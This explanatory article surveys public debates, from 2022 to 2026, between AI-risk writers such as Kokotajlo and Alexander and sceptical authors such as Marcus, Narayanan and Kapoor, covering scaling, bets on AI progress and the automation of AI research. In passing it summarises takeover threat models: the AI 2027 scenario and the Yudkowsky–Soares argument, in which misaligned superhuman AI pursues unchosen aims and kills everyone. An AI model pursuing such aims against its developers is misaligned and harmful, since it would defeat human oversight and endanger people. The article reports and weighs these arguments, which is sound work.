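# Public exchanges between AI safety researchers and authors of books that reject AI doom

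## Who has argued with whom, and about which books

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Since 2022, people in and around the field have argued in public with writers of popular books who think such a catastrophe is unlikely, too distant to plan for, or a distraction from damage that AI companies are doing now. They have argued in blog posts, on podcasts, on stage and, once, in a statement that people from both sides wrote together. Besides extinction, they disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether it will soon do the research that improves it, how long an economy takes to absorb it and what would keep it under human control. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traced the most urgent quarrels over AI policy back to this argument.

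### Terms

Speakers use the same few terms throughout, and do not always mean the same thing by them.

*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can. In Undark's 2024 podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, both accepted a definition of AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable task on its own. They and several colleagues wanted a tighter definition for their November 2025 joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. There they used *strong AGI* for systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. A forecast date for AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster is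 using.

*Superintelligence* is the next stage. Kokotajlo told Undark that he means AI much better than the best humans at every relevant cognitive task, such as law, coding, science and journalism. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a research problem because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line. They adjust a neural network's many internal connections until it scores well, and Kokotajlo compares the result to code that grew. Developers can measure what the network does far more easily than they can explain how it does it or predict what it would do in a situation they never tried.

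*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. *P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Kokotajlo gave Undark about 20% for AI killing everyone and about 70% for some sort of catastrophe, and the hosts treated the larger number as his P(doom). Someone else's P(doom) of 20% might refer to extinction alone, so it may not be comparable to his 70%.

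Finally, a *crux* is a point in a disagreement where, if one side changed its mind, its conclusion would change too. The two sides can disagree about what the cruxes are. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improvement is a crux for the blogger Scott Alexander but not for them, because they expect obstacles outside the AI system to hold back even a self-improving one.

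### The sceptical books

The two oldest books date from 2019, before ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wrote *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They argued that systems that only learn statistical patterns from data will stay untrustworthy until they also have common sense and some explicit knowledge of the world. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* the same year. She explained to general readers how the systems work, and argued that they lack anything like human understanding and that general intelligence is further off than enthusiasts suppose. She returned to that theme in Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation with Narayanan, where she said a big gap in current systems is their lack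 of metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking that tells a person how confident to be.

Marcus's 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley* is more about companies than machines. In it he describes the harms he expects from generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and calls for firm regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*, which has a misleading title, in September 2024. Collins (2026) explains in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil* that they think predictive AI, which forecasts things such as whether a defendant will break bail, mostly does not work, but are much more positive about generative AI. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell was surprised to find half of the book so hopeful, and blamed the publisher's marketing department for the title.

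Two more books followed in 2025. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con: How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*. They argue that companies use the label "AI" to sell products that do not work as promised, and that this harms workers, artists, patients and the supply of reliable information. Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, wrote *More Everything Forever*, a broader critique of the belief among technology billionaires and their admirers in superintelligence, space empires and endless growth. He thinks most of these are physically or technically implausible. Farrell (2025) reviewed Becker's book for Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*.

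### The other side

The best-known text on the other side is *AI 2027*, an online scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, AI systems take over AI research, superintelligence follows within months, and the United States and China race each other. dkalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that what happens next depends on whether people manage to align the systems. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them everyone dies. About a million people visited the website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviews many people in the field.

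Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. It was therefore not quite a flat prediction, though readers often take it for one. Its overall pace matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but by publication his median had moved to 2028.

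*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is starker than *AI 2027*, which has an ending in which people survive the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would end up with aims nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them, so governments should stop anyone from building it. Mounk noted in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations devoted to AI risk.

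Not everyone on this side is a safety researcher, though Kokotajlo is. He left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, where he works with Larsen and Lifland, a professional forecaster. Ajeya Cotra has spent years on questions such as what drives a neural network will pick up in training, which she discussed in a long interview with 80,000 Hours. Alexander is a psychiatrist and a very widely read blogger who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote its team's main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on which he argues for a high risk of extinction against guests who doubt it, including Marcus in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Alexander's and Shapira's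 backgrounds don't make their arguments worse, but a sceptic who beats one of them in an argument has not thereby refuted the research field.

### Why "anti-doom" is a poor label

Marcus is the worst fit for the category of writers who reject AI doom. In 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on the oversight of AI, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he has pressed for strong regulation since. In December 2025 he told Axios, in *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, that "you can't really align" large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He doubts that these models will ever bring the revolution their makers promised, but he thinks AGI is possible and could bring it, so he plainly sees something to worry about. He and Kokotajlo disagree largely about how and when AGI will arrive.

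Narayanan and Kapoor reject AI doom. When Undark asked whether AI will kill us all, Narayanan answered that he would have to say no. But he and Kapoor also reject the label of sceptic, and wrote in 2025: "Don't let the title fool you into thinking we are AI skeptics." They compare AI to electricity, and think their expectations for its effect on jobs are at the aggressive end of what economists predict. In their view, only people in Silicon Valley could mistake this for doubt about AI.

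Bender and Hanna object to asking how likely AI doom is. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast interview, Bender said that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that people have used the phrase mainly to raise money since John McCarthy coined it in 1955. She thinks the "doomers" who expect extinction and the "boosters" who expect utopia hold essentially the same position, because both believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable. She and Hanna therefore would not offer even a low P(doom).

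In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes "responsible" sceptics from people who dismiss current systems as "stochastic parrots" or announce that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Responsible sceptics, among whom he counts Narayanan, accept that AI is improving fast and doubt only the speed and scale of what the superintelligence camp expects. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a paper Bender co-wrote, and the claim about a wall echoes the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus. By Williams's test, the sceptics who wrote these books are not one camp, and an argument that works against one of them may not apply to another at all.

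### From *AI Snake Oil* to "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor matter most to the later exchanges, mainly for something they wrote after their book. *AI Snake Oil*, and the newsletter of the same name, dealt mostly with products already on sale. Collins thought the book's case against an existential threat was one of its weaker parts, though he granted that Narayanan and Kapoor have developed it a good deal since. They first did so in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. The timing was a coincidence, since the date followed from a symposium at the institute, but it made the two texts a natural pair.

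The thesis is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. On this view, a more capable model affects society only after a long series of steps, in which companies build products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change around them. Benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, so people have many chances to shape the outcome. Another part of the argument is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

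Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They tried to describe what they saw as the median outcome and attached no probabilities. The *AI 2027* team pressed them to sketch the world of 2035 or 2045, but they declined because they think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already holds the other view. This has made it hard to compare the accuracy of the two positions.

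By their own account, the essay quickly became the most influential thing either man had written. On 9 September 2025 they renamed the newsletter after it and announced plans to expand the essay into a book, which they would finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. As of 25 November 2026, Narayanan still listed it on his website as "an ongoing book project". For now, the current version of the argument is spread across the essay, the newsletter and the debates.

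### The main exchanges, 2022 to 2026

Podcast dates are dates of release.

- June 2022: Alexander and Marcus, blog posts in reply to each other.
- 22 June 2023: Mitchell and Yann LeCun against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, three of them prominent AI researchers and Tegmark a physicist; the Munk Debate, before an audience in Toronto.
- 11 November 2024: Kokotajlo and Narayanan, moderated podcast conversation for Undark.
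- 6 May 2025: Lifland and Kapoor, live online debate, which MacKenzie, in *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*, announced for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.
- 15 May 2025: Marcus and Shapira, podcast debate on Doom Debates.
- 4 June 2025: Kokotajlo and Narayanan again, moderated podcast debate, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025).
- 24 June 2025: Marcus, Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; two-hour podcast debate, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025).
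- By summer 2025: Kokotajlo and Kapoor, debate.
- Summer 2025: Alexander for the *AI 2027* team, written reply to the normal technology essay, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.
- By September 2025: Cotra and Narayanan, debate in the magazine Asterisk.
- 9 September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor, newsletter post answering Alexander in part.
- 12 November 2025: Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, joint written statement.
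- 19 June 2026: Kapoor and Kokotajlo, on stage in San Francisco, for the podcast Hard Fork (2026).

Spoken exchanges outnumber written ones, partly because some participants prefer them. Narayanan and Kapoor said in September 2025 that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year and preferred these to trading essays. They felt that Alexander's long reply mostly talked past them, and they did not answer it point by point because they feared doing the same to him. They added that it is easier to ask stupid questions in a private conversation that is edited before release.

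The participants also make their case separately, to friendlier or more neutral hosts. Lifland discussed *AI 2027* on AXRP in August 2026, and Narayanan explained the normal technology view that October in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Bender and Hanna have mostly made their case this way, through their book, interviews and their own satirical podcast. This is consistent with their position, since debating the probability of doom would require them to accept the question as legitimate.

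## Marcus and Alexander on whether larger models stop making mistakes

The case for catastrophe depends on AI improving until it can do most of what people can do. In June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Alexander and Marcus argued about whether scaling would be enough to reach that point. Scaling means training a model with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They argued mainly about OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that continued whatever text a user typed in.

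### The prompts

Alexander began on 7 June with *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought he had noticed a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of the same kind can do them, and the critics find new ones.

Alexander could check this because Marcus had published his prompts. In January 2020 Marcus listed questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and that August he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had corrected the model's answers to the published ones.

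In one prompt, there were two trophies on a table, another was added, and the model had to complete the total. GPT-2 had answered five, and the newer model answered three. In another, a person had dropped his clothes off at the dry cleaner's the day before and not picked them up, and the model had to say where they were. The original GPT-3 replied that he had a lot of clothes, while the newer version correctly answered that they were at the dry cleaner's.

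The third case is harder to mark. A defence lawyer finds his suit trousers stained on the day of a hearing, but owns a clean and stylish bathing suit. Both the original GPT-3 and the newer model had him wear the bathing suit to court, though the newer model's answer added that this would not normally be appropriate and suggested how he might excuse himself. Alexander gave the newer model half a mark. Marcus later cited the case as an example that still held up.

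Alexander counted five to seven correct responses from the newer model to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict one is. He gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He complained that none of Marcus's examples was evidence of a limit that larger models could not pass, though he did not think the results proved Marcus wrong about intelligence.

### Marcus's reply

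In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer to any given question had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he disputed what this implied.

Marcus replied in part by criticizing Alexander's method. Davis had pointed out that Alexander retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new model had started to get wrong. This is a good objection, because a model that gets half its answers right by luck will get about half of its failed questions right on a second try without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of Technology Review questions, he found a more modest improvement and some backsliding. Marcus added that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could rule out that the data included the published examples.

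Marcus mainly argued that the models lacked a model of the world, meaning a stable internal account of which things exist, where they are and what causes what. In his view, a language model learns which words tend to follow which. More text gives it more sequences to match, so it answers familiar questions correctly more often, but it has no account of the world to draw on when a question is unlike those it has seen. Fixing one error therefore doesn't remove the cause, and new errors appear elsewhere. Davis had just found an example when he told GPT-3 that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3's step-by-step answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

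Marcus had long made a version of this argument. He told Communications of the ACM that he pointed out examples of the problem in 1998, in much smaller neural networks. Researchers now call the problem distribution shift, in which a network does well on cases like its training data but badly on cases that differ from it.

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

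### Alexander's answer

Alexander turned the bet down in his second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, because he too expected GPT-4 to make plenty of mistakes. He disputed the inference that mistakes in current models showed a permanent limit. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. For the human brain he used 100 trillion, a figure he called irresponsible because brains and neural networks are not directly comparable. If that figure is anywhere near right, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain, and it already reasoned noticeably better than GPT-2. He could not see how Marcus concluded from this that no such model would ever match a brain.

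Alexander then questioned whether people have the sort of world model that Marcus found missing in GPT-3. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He noted that she was not missing any part of her brain and that she reasoned as adults do, only less well. He also cited the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a certain place always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, one man declined to talk about bears he had not seen. Alexander suggested that the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until the deepest layers behave something like logic. Understanding would then be a deep enough form of pattern-matching, and a larger network might develop it without anyone designing it in.

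One child and a short list of questions are weak evidence, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on the whole idea. Marcus also fairly answered the example of the peasants by saying that human lapses do not excuse a machine's, since nobody would call a machine an AGI for making arithmetic errors just because people make them.

Alexander's fallback argument matters more for the debate about catastrophe. He suggested that language models may do something different from what people do and still be powerful and dangerous. He imagined alien archaeologists who find that an AI killed everyone on Earth and conclude that it was only matching patterns from the lives of Caesar and Alexander the Great.

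He closed with five predictions:

- Before 2030 someone will release a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better (97%).
- Before 2030 one will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, so that it might beat a ten-year-old (66%).
- The first AGI will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 (90%).
- It will also do without the neurosymbolic systems Marcus favours, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules (66%).
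- It will need no further paradigm shift at all, beyond basics such as sensors and a longer memory for text (40%).

Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, objected that he had claimed only to have evidence, not proof. He cited BIG-bench, a large set of tests with 442 authors, in which some abilities improved with scale and others did not. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90% and the chance that it needs symbols at 80%, and accepted the last two predictions as bets. His example of such a shift was making the language model only one component of a larger system that also had a memory for explicit propositions.

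Alexander's *Open Thread 228* ended the exchange. He removed the word "proves" and compared their odds, which were 40% versus 10% for AGI without a paradigm shift and 66% versus 20% for AGI without symbols. He did not settle terms for a bet. Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days, which Alexander took as a sign that he should stop.

So both men expected models to improve but keep making mistakes. Marcus's general claim could hold even if a particular list of failures went out of date, but he did name a test for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked what a GPT-10 would still do badly if nobody added any new ideas. Marcus answered that if it was just a bigger GPT-3 and could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters, he would post a video admitting he was wrong. The psychologist Pinker made a claim in *Will future deep learning models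 with more parameters* that has since been tested. In the debate with Aaronson that followed, he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, because it had no way to represent what a person intends. People now use GPT-3's successors for both.

### The bet on images

Alexander's first post had grown out of a different argument, about OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The generator could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but often put the lipstick on the wrong figure. A reader called Vitor thought that fixing this would take a real model of the world and was about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander and Vitor made a $100 bet over this.

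Alexander reprinted the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). They listed five prompts, including a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and a raven with a key in its mouth on the shoulder of a woman in a library. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would draw each one ten times. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts. If the bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

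DALL-E 2 scored zero out of five in June 2022. That September, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had scored three. After readers objected, staff at the data-labelling company Surge checked the results and allowed only one. Surge gave DALL-E 3 a score of two in January 2024. Alexander gave a later version of Imagen three in December 2024, and ChatGPT 4o scored five on the final day of the bet. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

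Marcus agreed too, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he denied that the result showed mastery of compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. The prompts had been public for three years and might have entered the training data. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle. It failed all four times. Alexander had also reported a failure, on a request for a fox with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

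Memorisation can't be the full explanation, though, because Marcus also found that the model could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. In June 2025 he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed all four times to draw his favourite counterexample, a horse riding an astronaut. By April 2026, as Willison (2026) recorded on his weblog, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He may well be right, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that a model cannot learn a given task.

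### A measure both sides signed

A handful of prompts could not settle the question, but a broader test might do better. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed one that October. Its 33 authors include Marcus, as well as Bengio, Tegmark and Hendrycks, whom Marcus had debated four months earlier.

They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people and made each ability worth 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

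| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each side can cite these numbers to support its view. The total doubled in two years, and reasoning rose from zero to seven. But neither model could remember yesterday's conversation, and both scored zero out of four on the part of memory retrieval that tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. Marcus had complained about this unreliability since GPT-2.

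The scoring has problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubted that a system which cannot retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, yet under equal weights such a system loses only ten points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether a test built for people measures the same property in a machine. The measure has also become dated quickly. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model could not score higher on that part, whatever it proved.

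### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had meanwhile found someone to bet against in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was confident that AI would soon match leading human experts. On 30 December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. They may allow some tailoring to each task, using around a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

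Early in 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* graded that prediction correct. The judges have not yet had to rule on anything, so the status given below for each task, as of late 2026, is an estimate.

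- **Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot.** Open. GPT-5 got one point out of four for visual working memory, which includes questions about long videos, but it is now an old model.
- **Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text.** Probably met. *2025 in AI predictions* thought AI could perhaps do this a year ago.
- **Write obituaries and short biographies of New York Times quality without hallucinations.** Close, but the terms don't say how many clean ones in a row would count.
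- **Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case.** The same applies, and one invented case is enough to spoil a brief.
- **Learn almost any new video game within hours.** Doubtful. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. *Hurtling through 2026*, an August review of one forecaster's predictions, had put 80% on AI playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, which is an easier test.
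- **Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert.** Length is no longer much of an obstacle, so this depends on how strictly the judges read "bug-free".
- **Write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little or no human help.** Not shown, and a matter of taste.
- **Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay on the same terms.** Not shown either.
- **Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help.** Disputed, after a year of extraordinary results in mathematics.
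- **Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check.** Probably within reach already, though the agreed test is strict: twenty papers from different areas, all converted successfully.

Brundage can miss two and still win. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, he needs everything else, including the video games and the discovery.

AI's record has changed most in mathematics since the two men made the bet. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists the main events of 2026. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September and hundreds more results in October. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about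 the prime numbers. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the Lean community had confirmed the proof.

Writing that much checkable mathematics is good evidence that AI can do the proof-conversion task, although converting other people's papers is slightly different. The discovery task is harder to judge. De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs do not. Even a judge who rejects their definition could wonder whether an enormous proof that few people can follow has shifted a paradigm. The phrase "little or no human involvement" may be a bigger problem for Brundage, because Alpöge guided Claude for months.

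### Marcus on the results of 2026

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that current AI could not have managed it alone, and that it depended on resources that other fields, such as biology and business, lack. Claude had Lean to check its work, and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for Lean. Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

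Marcus had been less sure in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean that would not generalise at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, he expected the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The two men agree that checkable answers were essential but disagree about how much valuable work has such answers. Deep Blue is a poor guide to that because, unlike Claude, it was built for a single game. Aaronson's title was a joke about the critics' old phrase for language models, but many readers on social media took it for his own opinion.

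These exchanges do not quite settle whether Marcus was right about scaling. In a February 2025 column for Fortune, he called the failure of pure scaling to produce AGI the most underreported story in AI. Later, in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, he said his 2022 claim was that scaling training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Someone replied that models now handle all of his old GPT-2 examples.

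That narrow claim has held up fairly well, partly because the companies stopped relying on pure scaling. They now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for right answers, and let them work through a problem at length before replying. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a critique from February 2025, counters that such systems are still language models with extra training. Marcus can answer that Lean is the kind of symbolic tool he wanted. He foresaw this difficulty in 2022, when he warned that if the first AGI were a hybrid, both camps could claim it. The test he gave Aaronson probably won't settle the dispute either, since nobody is going to build a GPT-10 that is just a bigger GPT-3.

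In his latest reply, in May 2026, Alexander argued that it hardly matters whether Marcus is right. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* supposes that he is, and that AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Alexander then applied Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next such idea is about as long as the time since the last. If *s* years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *s*/(*s* + *t*). Nine years after the transformer, that gives a 50% chance of a new paradigm within another nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

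The calculation is reliable only if the rule is, and it assumes that one new idea would be enough and that it would be the right one. Marcus could doubt both assumptions. But someone who thinks language models are a dead end still needs another argument to show that AGI is far away.

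## Whether AI can automate AI research

Alexander's estimate of the wait for a new paradigm assumed that researchers would keep having big ideas at roughly the same rate as before. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the research and speed it up. If he is right, it doesn't matter much which ideas today's language models are missing, because later models will find them.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's version begins at an earlier stage, with AI that beats people only at AI research.

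### From coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo first described the steps by which he expected AI to automate AI research in his November 2024 conversation with Narayanan for Undark. In his account, AI first learns to write the code that AI research needs. It still lacks research taste, so it runs uninformative experiments or misreads the results. The companies then train it to have better taste, until it can do the whole research process without people. Kokotajlo would not yet call this system AGI, because it might still be a bad lawyer or therapist, but he thought it would make a company's research at least ten times faster. He expected superintelligence to follow the automated research engineer, probably in less than a year.

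In June 2025, on the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo told Narayanan that in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI automates coding and AI research and reaches superintelligence in 2027, then transforms the economy in 2028. He conceded that a superintelligence would still have to learn from real-world data and deal with physical obstacles, but he expected it to do both faster than people. When Narayanan said that 2027 would look much like 2025, Kokotajlo agreed, because in his scenario most of the change up to then happens inside AI companies. An economy that still looks ordinary is therefore not yet evidence against his scenario.

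In 2024 Narayanan thought AI was bad at AI research, but he saw a nontrivial chance of automating it within five or ten years. He called it "one of the most automatable things", far simpler than being a doctor, and in 2025 described it as "a purely computational problem". He mainly disputed what would follow, arguing that an AI that can do AI research doesn't thereby have the skills of thousands of other professions. He also expected social obstacles to hold back its further development. Kokotajlo replied that automated researchers would invent new methods, including ones that let AI learn on the job as fast as a person. Narayanan said he could not rule this out logically, but thought it unlikely.

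### The 25-fold estimate

Kokotajlo told Narayanan that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI became slightly better at it than the best human researchers. At that rate, a company would make a year's progress in about two weeks. He called this a hasty, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

For one of its methods, his team asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power, which they need to run experiments. If a company's automated researchers work 30 times as fast as people but have the same number of chips, they have a thirtieth of the computing power that people would have for each experiment they think of. The net speed-up is therefore 30 divided by the slowdown that the polled researchers expected from such a cut. If the polled researchers expected to work at half speed, for example, the net speed-up would be 15.

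The team also looked for ways to make each step of the research process more efficient and added up the gains. They combined the results and lowered the total to be cautious.

Kokotajlo didn't tell Narayanan what the polled researchers had answered, but for the poll alone to give 25, they would have had to say that researchers who lost 97% of their computing power would keep five-sixths of their speed. That is hard to believe when AI companies spend so much on chips, so the step-by-step method probably gave the higher figure. Few of those polled can have worked under the conditions they were asked to imagine. The team did no such calculation for other fields, such as rocketry or plumbing, so the figure of 25 applies only to AI research.

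### Why the last few per cent matter

Narayanan's general objection to large speed-ups was that once people remove one bottleneck, the slowest remaining step becomes the new one. A very fast surgeon, for example, does little to speed up a whole hospital. He also gave the example of the internet, which let people look up facts instantly instead of going to a library. It didn't make knowledge work ten times more productive, as people had expected, because looking things up was only one step in a longer process.

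A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and let *s* be how many times faster AI does that share. If a project used to take one year, the part that AI doesn't touch still takes 1 − *p* years, and the rest now takes *p*/*s* years. So:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

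With *s* at 30, as in Kokotajlo's example, the results are:

| Share of the work automated (*p*) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 7.7 |
| 99% | 23.3 |
| 100% | 30 |

This is only an illustration, since neither man used the formula in the debate, and it leaves out the shortage of computing power that Kokotajlo's poll was about. But it shows that they would have to disagree about *p*, the share of the work AI does. If people still do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can't make the whole process more than ten times faster. To make it 25 times faster with *s* at 30, AI has to do more than 99% of the work. Kokotajlo thinks *p* will reach 1, or close enough, once AI has research taste. Someone who thinks people will keep even a small part of the job should expect a much smaller speed-up.

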